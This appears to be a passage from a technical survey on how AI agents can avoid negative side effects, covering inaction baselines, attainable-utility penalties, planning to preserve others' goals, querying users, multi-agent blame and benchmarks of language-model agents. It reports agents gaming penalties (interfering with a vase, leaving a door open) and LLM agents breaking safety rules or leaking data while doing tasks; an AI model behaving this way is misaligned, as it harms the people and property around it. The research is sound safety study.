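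If the agent receives a penalty of 1 whenever the real vase is broken and the simulated one is intact, its expected penalty is 0.16, although it has done nothing. If it also receives the penalty when only the simulated vase breaks, the expected penalty doubles to 0.32.

The agent can avoid this penalty by holding on to the vase so that it cannot break. The real vase is then never in worse condition than the one it is compared with, and the penalty for losses falls from 0.16 to 0. The noise therefore gives the agent a reason to interfere, whereas a constant penalty would be harmless because it would not affect the agent's choices.

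An agent penalized for any difference between the real and simulated worlds does best by bringing about whichever outcome was already more likely. If the vase breaks by itself with probability 0.8, the expected penalty for doing nothing is again 0.32. If the agent smashes the vase, the worlds differ only when the simulated vase survives, so the expected penalty falls to 0.2.

There are two ways to make the penalty for doing nothing zero. The agent can use the same random events in the real and simulated worlds, so that the simulated vase breaks exactly when the real one does. Or it can compare expected values before acting, as AUP does. If the agent does nothing, the vase has an 80% chance of surviving, the same as in the baseline, so there is no penalty. This works only if both values are expected values. If the agent compares the actual outcome with an expected 0.8, it receives a penalty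 of 0.8 in the 20% of cases where the vase breaks, so the average penalty is 0.16 again.

The table gives the expected penalty for losses when the vase breaks by itself with probability 0.2.

| What the agent does | Separate random events | Same random events | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smashes the vase | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The same arithmetic shows why Krakovna and colleagues' proof about future tasks does not extend to a stochastic world. Consider a future task that requires the vase, and ignore discounting. The real agent gets the task's reward only if both it and the reference agent still have an intact vase. If the real agent does nothing and the two vases break independently, its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it protects its own vase, its expected reward is 0.8, so it gains 0.16 by interfering.

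In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues discuss a visitor who enters a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to let this happen in those cases, and to avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. They conclude that the agent should compare the outcome with what would have happened on that occasion without it, not with an average over all occasions. A simulator can do this by reusing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random events. They found it unclear how to do this outside a simulation, where nobody can replay the visit without the agent.

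Expected values avoid that difficulty but lose some information. Suppose the agent carries the vase to another room, out of the visitor's way, and has a 10% chance of dropping it. The vase has a 90% chance of surviving whether or not the agent moves it, so the penalty is zero. Yet in 9% of cases the agent destroys a vase that the visitor would not have broken. A penalty of zero is right if the aim is to protect the owner's chances of keeping the vase, but too low if the aim is to stop the agent from causing damage.

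SafeLife handles noise by averaging over many states. At the end of an episode, the benchmark records 1,000 further states of the world as the agent left it and 1,000 of a world in which the agent did nothing, then compares how often each kind of cell occupies each place. With spawners, even two worlds without an agent differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. Wainwright and Eckersley report that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of states recorded, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states. The method suits patterns that keep dying and regrowing, because a long record of one world then contains nearly everything that could have happened. It doesn't suit irreversible changes such as a vase breaking, because a long record of one room doesn't show how often the vase would have survived.

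### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible standard, which is false for a moving car. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driving agent with a stepwise baseline may conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues describe a related problem on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for the spill.

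They suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but concede that it is hard to define one without reference to the task. In their 2020 paper, they argue instead that the baseline need not be safe, because it only has to represent what happens by default. Any bad results of the default are not the agent's side effects, since the agent did not cause them. This is reasonable for the sushi, but less so for a car that the agent itself has driven onto the winding road.

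An inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode handles that case better. If the agent started with a parked car, the car stays parked in the baseline, so both the crash and the coffee count as the agent's effects. But if the agent took the wheel of a moving car, the baseline again includes a crash.

The stepwise baseline also gives an agent no reason to clean up after itself. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent has to leave a house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the simulated future contains a broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline. Closing the door would not cancel the earlier penalty. If the agent is penalized for any change, as in AUP, closing the door adds to the penalty because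 it alters what was about to happen. The agent therefore walks away and lets the vase break.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, so the door stays closed and the vase survives. This baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it also brings back the risk that the agent will return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt. They argue that undoing an action is bad only if the action's effect was part of the task, and that the task reward should make this distinction. If the agent earns a reward at every step the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue, it will keep the vase intact provided that reward exceeds the penalty. The designer then has to describe the finished task accurately but doesn't have to list what the agent should leave alone.

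Some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing, as Turner and colleagues note in their SafeLife paper. The baseline can then be some other cautious choice. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use an AUP-style penalty for deviating from such a choice, and adjust the penalty's weight during use to keep the rate of violations near a target. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a proposal by Kosoy that compares agents able to hand any decision to a person with an agent that always does so. In a self-driving car, handing over control is safer than doing nothing only if the person can take the wheel in time.

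## How does an agent learn which changes matter, and to whom?

A good baseline identifies the changes that an agent caused, but not whether anyone minds them. Attainable utility and future-task rewards use the agent's own abilities as a guide to which changes matter, but people's abilities may be different. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still reach the object, but a shorter person no longer can.

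Designers cannot count on users to list such harms in advance. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect users to leave more out of their goals as planners begin to use models learned from data. People who build a model by hand have to think about the part of the world it describes, whereas users who are given a learned model may not know which fluents it contains and may expect the planner to respect social norms as a person would. However, a large learned model may also contain fluents for side effects that the user never thought of, which would at least let a planner detect them.

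### What a plan leaves others able to do

Klassen and colleagues judge a plan by whether others can still reach their goals afterwards. Their main example is a robot truck that drives to a factory across a grid where a beaver and a raccoon live. The truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and the animals cannot enter an oily square. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it cuts the animals off from all three places. It can clean as many as three squares on the way.

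They define three kinds of side effect:

- A fluent side effect is a change in a fluent that the goal did not require, such as oil on a clean square.
- A goal side effect occurs if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but cannot reach it afterwards, whatever it does.
- A policy side effect occurs if another agent could have reached a goal by following a particular policy, but that policy no longer works. If there is oil on the raccoon's usual path, the truck has caused a policy side effect even if another path to the fountain is still clean.

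A plan that blocks a goal also defeats every policy for reaching it, but a plan can defeat a policy without blocking the goal.

These definitions correct the ranking of the disk agent's two plans. When side effects are counted in fluents, deleting the paper has one and backing it up first has two. But if a colleague may want to read the paper and knows how to restore files from tape, deleting the only copy blocks that goal, while backing it up first keeps the goal reachable. Backing up therefore has fewer goal side effects. Under either plan, the policy "open the file on the disk" no longer works, so a designer who wants to spare the colleague any inconvenience would have to look for other ways to free space.

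The designer supplies a list of goals that others may have, and can give each one a weight. If each weight is the probability that the next agent will have that goal, the plan with the lowest score is the one most likely to leave that agent able to achieve its goal.

### Turning side effects into costs

Existing planners can already find the cheapest plan when actions have costs. Klassen and colleagues therefore rewrite the planning problem so that the cheapest plan is the one with the fewest side effects. For fluent side effects, the rewriting works as follows:

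1. Once the plan has reached the goal, the planner adds an "end" action, after which it can no longer use any of the agent's real actions.
2. The planner must then check off every fluent that the goal does not mention. This is free if the fluent still has its starting value and costs 1 if it has changed.
3. The new goal requires the planner to have checked off all of these fluents.

The total cost equals the number of fluent side effects. The agent carries out only the part of the plan before "end".

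For policy side effects, the planner checks off the other agents' plans instead. There is no penalty if a plan would still work from some step onwards, which the planner determines by goal regression. Otherwise, the penalty is the weight of that goal and plan.

Goal side effects take more computation because the planner has to check whether another agent could reach its goal in any way. After the truck arrives, the planner saves a copy of the state and plans on the beaver's behalf. If it gets the beaver to the tree, it marks that goal as done with no penalty. If it gives up, it adds a penalty equal to the goal's weight. It then restores the saved state and tries the next goal.

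The ordinary planner took 0.5 seconds to find a plan for the truck. That plan changed 17 fluents and blocked all three of the animals' goals. Minimising the number of changed fluents reduced it to 13, but the plan still blocked all three goals. Minimising the number of blocked goals reduced it from three to one, and planning took 38 seconds.

The other problems involved aircraft carrying passengers, robots painting floor tiles and hoists storing crates. The table shows how many of the other agents' plans stopped working and how many of their goals became unreachable under different planners.

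| Problem | Failed plans: ordinary planner | Failed plans: fewest changed fluents | Failed plans: fewest failed plans | Blocked goals: ordinary planner | Blocked goals: fewest changed fluents | Blocked goals: fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Aircraft B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Painting A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Painting C | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
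| Storage A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Minimising change is an unreliable way to protect others. In the problem Painting A, it reduced the number of changed fluents from six to two but made a goal unachievable that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues explain in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that no robot in this domain can stand on a painted tile, so one badly placed tile can matter more than several harmless changes.

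When the planner minimised blocked goals, it blocked none in any of the 11 problems other than the truck's. But the ordinary planner also blocked none in seven of them, so these problems are a weak test. Klassen and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of concept and decline to draw general conclusions about plan quality.

The method also slows down when the model contains irrelevant objects. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in Storage C by adding useless duplicates, the total time to minimise failed plans rose from about 7 seconds to 3.5 minutes, while ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds. This is a concern for the large learned models that would make side effects visible.

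The other agents act only after the truck has finished, so nothing else changes the world while the truck is working. The planner also tests each goal separately, starting from the same saved state. If two animals wanted wood and the truck left enough for only one, the planner would count the wood as available to both. Klassen and colleagues also warn that an agent may do more damage to goals missing from the list in order to protect those on it.

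### Giving the agent a share of other people's rewards

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their agent receives its usual reward r₁ while it works. When it reaches a final state s′, it also receives a reward for the prospects of whoever acts next:

α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′).

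Each V is a value function that another agent might have, so V(s′) is the reward that agent could expect starting from s′. P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other agents' rewards.

In the test world, two agents act one after the other. To build a box, each must collect wood and a hammer and unlock a factory with the only key. With α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second can't build anything. With a small positive α₂, the first agent returns the key on its way out. With larger values, it makes bigger sacrifices, such as carrying extra wood to the factory. The agents' combined reward is highest at an intermediate value of α₂. Above that value, the first agent gives up more than the second gains.

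An agent with this reward may also help others without being asked, like the vigilant agents that Weld and Etzioni thought users would find annoying. To discourage only harm, Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward if it leaves somebody worse off than at the start, but gains nothing by leaving them better off. This baseline would give the agent a reason to interfere if the world changed while it was acting, but in this setting nobody else acts until the agent has finished.

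They also tried rewarding the agent for the worst of the possible outcomes. In their example, several agents want to play with a doll, one after another. An agent rewarded for the average outcome leaves the doll close to most of the others. An agent rewarded for the worst outcome puts it where the longest walk any of the others must make is as short as possible. An agent that only avoids losses leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would leave one of the others worse off.

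A designer can also give each person a separate coefficient. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crosses somebody's garden, and each intrusion is a loss of 20 to the owner. An agent that gives the owner a coefficient of 1 walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, an intrusion counts as a loss of 200, so the agent accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to walk around as well. The coefficients determine whose interests take priority when people disagree, and a designer cannot derive them from the mathematics.

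### When others act at the same time

Alamdari and colleagues also considered agents that work at the same time. At every step, the caring agent receives a share α₂ of the reward it believes the other agent has just earned. In the box-building world, this gave three outcomes, with α₁ fixed at 1:

| α₂ | What the caring agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
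| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Builds its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the caring agent's reward by 1 and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂, the weight the caring agent gives the other's reward, exceeds 1/90. Letting the other agent go first transfers 8 points from the caring agent to the other, so the caring agent does it only if it values the other's reward above its own. A very small weight on the other's reward is therefore enough to produce most of the benefit.

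This version drops the assumption that others wait their turn, but it still assumes that the other agent follows a fixed policy and that the caring agent knows how the other is rewarded. Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to obtain realistic estimates of other agents' rewards or values. They also note that different agents may measure reward on different scales. If the other agent in the table measured its rewards in units a hundred times smaller, all its numbers would be a hundred times larger, and even an α₂ of 0.02 would make the caring agent wait for the key.

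When the agent receives the others' rewards only at the end, it may have a reason never to finish, because not finishing puts off the penalty for harm it has already done. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from every state.

### Putting itself in another's place

An agent that knows nothing about other people's rewards could assume that they resemble its own. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) takes this approach. Its agent estimates how well off another agent is from the reward it would itself get in the other's position. It doesn't need to know how the other agent learns or what it wants, but the method works only if the two share some interests. The leaking truck can drive over oil, so it would estimate that the beaver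 has lost nothing.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, combined this kind of perspective-taking with a penalty for side effects. Their grid worlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent's only explicit reward is for reaching a goal square quickly. Smashing vats can open a shortcut, and some vats contain a trapped person. The agent itself becomes trapped if it walks into a vat, so it can learn from experience how bad it is to be trapped.

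In the simplest world with no trapped person, agents without the penalty left 4% of vats intact, while agents with the complete method left 99% intact. When saving somebody required a detour, agents with the complete method saved the person in 99.8% of episodes, and agents with only the goal reward never did. The empathy term explains the rescues, since agents with the penalty but no empathy term did not save anyone either.

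The evidence that the agents can balance the two concerns is weaker. Tong and colleagues designed one world so that a careless rescue would break an extra vat. In that world, 52% of vats survived with the complete method and 56% with the empathy term alone, so the penalty did not protect more vats, although the example path shown for the trained agent does avoid the unnecessary damage.

### Side effects on what people believe

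Side effects can also change what people know or believe. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, call these changes epistemic effects. They point out that if somebody eats the cake in the fridge without telling you, you will still believe you can have it after dinner. If somebody changes your password, you no longer know how to get into your account. An epistemic effect can leave a person with a new true belief, with a false belief, or not knowing what is true.

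Goal side effects don't capture this kind of harm, because a goal counts as reachable if some sequence of actions achieves it, whether or not the person knows the sequence. After the password change, typing the new password still opens the account, so the goal still counts as reachable. Similarly, if a household robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards, getting each pan still counts as a reachable goal, though the owner can't find any of them.

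A small physical change may be dangerous because of what it makes people believe. If a robot knocks over a "wet floor" sign, it breaks nothing, but the next person may walk in without taking care. Even a true belief can mislead. If a robot leaves a cupboard open, somebody may see that there is food inside but not see the expiry date.

*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, describes a way for an agent to avoid some of these effects. A general solution would need a realistic model of human belief, one that accounts for how people forget things, hold contradictory beliefs and fail to draw obvious conclusions. The agent would also have to recognise that some false beliefs are socially acceptable, such as a child's belief in the tooth fairy.

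### Asking which things may change

An agent that is unsure what people mind can ask them. In the example from *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a person tells a robot to turn off a switch, and doors, boxes and a carpet lie between the robot and the switch. The robot's model is a factored MDP, which describes each state by a list of features, such as whether the carpet is clean. Zhang and colleagues hold that a robot should change only the features its user has explicitly permitted it to change.

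The robot treats every unknown feature as locked, and its fallback is the best policy that changes none of them. It may then ask about a limited number of features, and the difficulty is choosing which ones.

Suppose that three features are unknown: whether the robot may dirty the carpet, move a box and leave a door open. It has four possible routes:

| Route | Changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The long way round | Nothing | 4 |
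| Across the carpet | Carpet | 8 |
| Past the box | Box | 7 |
| Past the box and through the door | Box and door | 12 |

Let C be the features the user would in fact allow the robot to change, and let V(C) be the value of the best route that changes nothing else. If the robot asks about the features in a set Q, it learns which of them belong to C and can then earn V(Q ∩ C). Its regret is the amount it misses by not having asked about everything. Minimax regret means choosing the question whose worst-case regret is smallest:

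minimise over Q the value of max [V(C) − V(Q ∩ C)],

where the maximum runs over all possible sets C.

If the robot can ask about only one feature, the worst cases are:

| Question | Worst case | Best allowed route | What the robot earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Only the box and door may change | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Box | The box and door may change | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Door | The box and door may change | 12 | 4 | 8 |

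The robot therefore asks about the box. Asking about the door alone is useless, because no route changes only the door. With two questions, it should ask about the box and the door, which reduces the worst-case regret to 4. That worst case occurs when the carpet is the only thing the robot is allowed to change. With three questions, the regret is zero.

If each feature has an even chance of being allowed, asking about the carpet gives a higher average value than asking about the box, (8 + 4)/2 = 6 compared with (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5. Minimax regret favours asking about the box because that brings the robot closer to the route worth 12, even though one question can never make that route available. A designer who has reasonable probabilities for the user's answers may do better by comparing averages.

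A badly chosen question lowers the robot's reward but does not endanger the carpet, because the robot does not change any feature it has not asked about. This protection holds as long as the model contains all the features that matter and the user answers correctly. In a shorter version of the paper, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Zhang and colleagues report that their method chooses questions much faster than a more exhaustive search and chooses better questions than the best known heuristic.

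If the long way round were closed, the robot would need permission for at least one change before it could do anything. In later work, Zhang and colleagues try to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In the example, refusals for the carpet and the box would prove that no safe route exists, because every remaining route changes one or the other, so the robot would not have to ask about the door. If there is no safe route, the robot stops, as Weld and Etzioni's agent does when a dont-disturb constraint rules out every plan. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that stopping doesn't help a user who would accept some damage and wants the agent to keep it small.

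### When the user is wrong about the agent

A user can also state an objective that would work in the world as they imagine it but fails in the real one. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches, and so rewards the robot for the wrong outcome. No reward function can fix this, because one that makes the robot press the right switch will look wrong to the user, who expects that switch to lead to the unsafe state.

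Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the robot should work out what the user expected to happen and try to achieve that. Their algorithm needs a model of the user's beliefs about the robot, and proceeds as follows:

1. It works out which policies would be optimal for the stated reward if the user's beliefs were true.
2. If one of these policies visits a state, the user can't have wanted the robot to avoid that state. The algorithm treats all other states as possibly forbidden.
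3. If all of these policies visit a state, it may be one that the user wants the robot to reach.
4. Using the robot's true abilities, the algorithm looks for a policy that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state.
5. If there is no such policy, it asks the user about the states that stand in the way, and tries again.

Suppose a robot can take a moving walkway the user has never heard of. The stated reward may make the walkway attractive, but no policy in the user's model uses it. The robot therefore asks before entering any state along the walkway, unless it can reach the goal by a route the user expected.

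The researchers tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world with simulated users who always answered correctly. The algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, and even the largest grids took less than five minutes. Zhang and colleagues' method, run with every feature unknown and two features per query, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, which it spent calculating a set of candidate policies that grows exponentially. A modified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence of what the user wants, took less than a second but violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

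The robot is guaranteed not to violate an expectation only if the algorithm has the right model of the user's beliefs, and the researchers gave it that model. The algorithm also requires the probability of entering a forbidden state to be exactly zero. If every route carries a small chance of entering one, no policy is acceptable, and the robot faces the same problem as Friday did with forbidden states. Mechergui and Sreedharan's definitions allow expectations with other limits, such as visiting a state at most 1% of the time, but their algorithm does not handle them.

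### Seven ways in which side effects differ

People often discover a side effect only after the agent has gone to work. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the company had begun selling the machines in Asia. An agent in use therefore has to learn from what people tell it, and how well it can do so depends on the kind of side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties:

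| Property | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm the effect does |
| Reversibility | Whether the agent or anybody else can undo it |
| Avoidability | Whether the agent can do its task without causing it |
| Frequency | How often it happens |
| Stochasticity | Whether it always follows when the conditions for it arise, or only sometimes |
| Observability | How much of it the agent can observe, if anything |
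| Exclusivity | Whether it stops the agent from finishing its task |

A side effect can be rare overall but common for some users. Few people sleep on the floor next to a running vacuum cleaner, but in some homes it could happen every day.

Of the ten methods that Saisubramanian and colleagues compare, eight deal only with side effects that are certain to occur under the right conditions. Probabilistic side effects are harder to learn about. Suppose a robot pushing a box has a 20% chance of scratching the wall. It has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of pushing ten boxes without leaving a scratch, and if its owner hasn't complained by then, it may conclude that its route is harmless. Rarer damage is easier to miss. If the chance of a scratch is 1% per push, the robot has a 90% chance of getting through ten pushes without a complaint.

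Partial observation makes it difficult to match a complaint to its cause. If a robot can't tell whether it is on a rug or bare floor, the user may object one time and not the next, even though the robot's belief about where it is stays the same. Saisubramanian and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also distinguish between observing an effect and recognising that it is unwelcome, since a robot may see a scratch but have no reason to avoid making another.

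### How much of the task to give up

Once the agent has learned a penalty from feedback, it has to weigh that penalty against the task. The two may have different units, such as minutes of delay and scratches on a wall, so adding them requires an exchange rate that users may find hard to give. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein avoided this by ranking the objectives. The agent first calculates how well it could do the task. The user then sets a slack, the most task performance the agent may give up, and the agent reduces side effects as far as it can within that limit.

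Suppose a robot can push a box across a rug in 10 minutes or around it in 12. With a slack of one minute, it crosses the rug and dirties it, but with a slack of two minutes, it goes around. The user doesn't have to decide how many minutes a clean rug is worth in general.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give the rule for an MDP. In state s, the agent may choose any action a for which

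max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ,

where Q₁ is the expected task reward, the maximum is over all actions a′, and δ is the slack. Among these actions, it chooses those that keep the side-effect penalty lowest. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 4, the agent may give up 0.2 at each decision. If it did so at every step forever, the discounted total would be 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4, so it can never exceed the slack. But the rule may be stricter than the user intended. A single detour that costs 1 all at once is well within the total of 4, and the agent still may not take it.

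A constrained MDP limits expected harm, however much reward the agent loses as a result. A slack limits only the loss of reward, so Saisubramanian and colleagues consider their slack-based method unsuitable for safety-critical side effects. It suits side effects like puddles and dirty rugs, where people would rather have an imperfect robot than none.

### What different kinds of feedback can teach

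The kind of feedback determines how much the agent can learn from each answer and how much work it causes.

| What the person does | What the agent learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Gives permission to change a feature | Every route that changes only permitted features is acceptable | The model must include the feature |
| Suggests a better action | What to do in that situation | Somebody has to watch the agent |
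| Reports a penalty for a side effect | How bad the effect was | The damage has already happened |
| Chooses one of several complete plans | Which plan is acceptable | The person has to study whole plans |

Asking permission takes the least effort for features the agent knows about, because one answer covers every situation in which the feature might change. Choosing between complete plans takes more effort but has an advantage the other methods lack. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise note that a person may know about effects missing from the agent's model and can reject a plan because of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that any kind of feedback may be biased or late, and that the agent and the person may describe the same situation in different terms.

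The agent can also infer people's preferences from the state of the world before it starts, using a method by Shah and others that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe. If an intact vase stands in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care to walk around it. The agent can draw this conclusion only if it knows how the room would look if nobody had cared, so it needs a good model of how vases break.

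People can also change the environment instead of teaching the agent. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, propose this as a complement to learning from feedback. For example, the rug's owner could roll it up before the robot arrives, so the robot's model wouldn't need to include rugs. This works even when the agent's model lacks the necessary features, as long as the person is free to rearrange the space and the robot doesn't keep changing its routes.

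### Damage that no agent causes alone

Agents that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's example, warehouse robots carry shelves through a narrow corridor. One large shelf leaves enough room for people to pass, but several at once block the way. Testing the robots one at a time would not reveal this side effect.

In their method, each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor, which knows the penalty for every combination of shelves, then calculates the joint penalty R(s) and divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced it. For robot i, let m be the lowest penalty that would have been possible if only the things under that robot's control had been different, such as the size of its shelf. Its share of the blame is in proportion to

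bᵢ = ½ [R* + ε + R(s) − m],

where R* is the highest possible penalty and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The shares add up to R(s). Each robot then plans again, with its share as a penalty of lower priority than its task.

Suppose two robots block the corridor and incur the maximum penalty of 10. Robot A could have carried a small shelf, which would have reduced the penalty to 2. Robot B had only large shelves to carry. Ignoring ε, b is ½(10 + 8) = 9 for A and ½(10 + 0) = 5 for B, so A receives 6.4 of the penalty and B 3.6. The robot that could have helped receives more of the blame, but the formula still assigns B part of a penalty it could not have changed by itself.

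Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulated warehouses, kitchens and underwater sample collection. It reduced the penalty more than the alternatives did, even when only half the robots changed their policies. With 100 robots, the full method took about six minutes for the underwater problems and almost five hours for the kitchens.

They also tested two real robots making deliveries on a map where some side effects were inevitable. The table shows the share of time the robots spent in states with side effects.

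| Method | Time in states with side effects |
|---|---|
| Each robot considers only its task | 40.3% |
| Blame based on a standard measure of each robot's contribution | 38.9% |
| Caring rewards adapted from Alamdari and colleagues | 46.8% |
| Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method | 10.3% |

The caring robots did worse than those that ignored side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that the joint penalties were small with only two robots, so each robot was less cautious. The comparison is not entirely fair to Alamdari and colleagues, because they designed their rewards for a single learning agent among other agents whose policies are fixed.

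The method requires that the robots not affect one another's movements or task rewards, and in these tests they did not. In a real corridor, a robot that stops for another would violate that assumption. The monitor also has to know in advance which combinations people mind, or learn this from their feedback. But a user who finds the corridor blocked may complain about the robots as a group without knowing which of them could have taken another route.

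## How well do planners built on language models avoid side effects?

Most of the planners described so far used an explicit model of states and actions. Many agents now plan with a language model instead, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A user types a request such as "free some disk space", and the language model proposes a command. Other software runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the language model proposes the next command. Nobody has to write the goal in symbols or list what each command does.

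### Planning without a list of effects

The 1994 planner tested an action's listed effects against its constraints before adding the action to a plan. When a language model writes a clean-up script and proposes to run it, the script has no such list to test. It might delete one temporary file or everything on the disk. A planner built on the model can't compute the state after each action, so it can't prove that a dont-disturb constraint holds in every state.

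Other guarantees no longer hold, for similar reasons. A shield requires an abstraction that covers everything the environment might do. A limit on execution risk requires the probability of each outcome and observation, and an inaction baseline requires a prediction of what would happen without the agent. Adding "never delete a file that has no backup" to the instructions makes such a deletion less likely but does not rule it out.

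An agent may contain a model of its environment even if that model isn't stated explicitly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an outsider can work out an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. For example, an auditor who wants to know how often backups fail can offer the agent two goals, "at most k of the next n backups fail" and "more than k of them fail". The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. A good agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of k at which its choice switches is close to the expected number of failures.

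The proof requires the agent to achieve at least 1 − δ times the best possible success rate on every goal of this kind, where δ is below ½. With δ = 0.1 and a true failure rate of 5%, by Cifuentes' formula, the estimate is within about one percentage point of the true rate if the goals cover 1,000 backups. No current language model is known to be that reliable on such long goals. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out the permanent loss of a file. The proof therefore doesn't give designers a practical way to check a planner for irreversible harm.

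### A household robot that has to search

Without a proof, designers have to rely on tests. In *SPOC*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated one-armed robot in a house. Each of the 25 tasks combined an ordinary chore with one that involved a hazard: fire, water, injury, damage to objects or contaminated food. Some safety rules set a deadline, such as closing a tap within three steps of opening it. Others set a condition to meet before an action, such as cleaning a bowl before putting an apple in it.

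The researchers reported two rates:

- The sub-goal success rate is the share of a task's parts that the robot completes.
- The constraint-based success rate is the share of tasks in which the robot completes every part and breaks no safety rule.

Two versions of the test, both run with GPT-5 mini, show the effect of partial observation. In one, the robot could go straight to any object, even one it had never seen. In the other, it had to search. Searching lowered the sub-goal success rate from 51% to 39% and the constraint-based rate from 36% to 24%. The second drop amounts to three of the 25 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain, although both figures are averages over three runs.

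For these results, the instructions stated the safety rules. When the rules were left out, GPT-5 mini's constraint-based rate fell to 0%, and two other ways of prompting it raised the rate only to 1.3% and 2.7%. Kim and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b and six Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The best was o4-mini, which scored 28% with the rules stated and 1.3% without them. Every other model scored 0% without them.

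A robot that harms nothing but leaves a chore unfinished also scores zero, so a rate of 0% does not mean that the robot did harm in every task. Still, these models almost never did the whole job safely unless somebody told them the rules. The 1994 framework also needed somebody to list the harms, and the language models here still needed this despite their general knowledge of kitchens. All ten models are small or date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

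### Finishing the task and doing harm

In *BeSafe-Bench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents on a broader set of 1,312 tasks involving websites, phones, household robots and robot arms. They used GPT-5 to rewrite ordinary tasks so that each carried a risk, such as leaking confidential data from an online shop. They judged the results using both fixed rules and GPT-5.

| Setting | Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
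|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | GPT-5 | 24.6% | 9.6% |
| Phone | GPT-5 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Household planning | GPT-5 | 65.8% | 24.8% |
| Robot arm | OpenVLA-OFT | 56.9% | 35.2% |

The robot-arm agent safely completed 35.2% of its tasks, the highest rate for any agent in any setting. GPT-5 caused no harm in 68% of phone tasks, but in about three quarters of those it failed to do what the user wanted, and an agent that gets stuck early has few chances to do damage.

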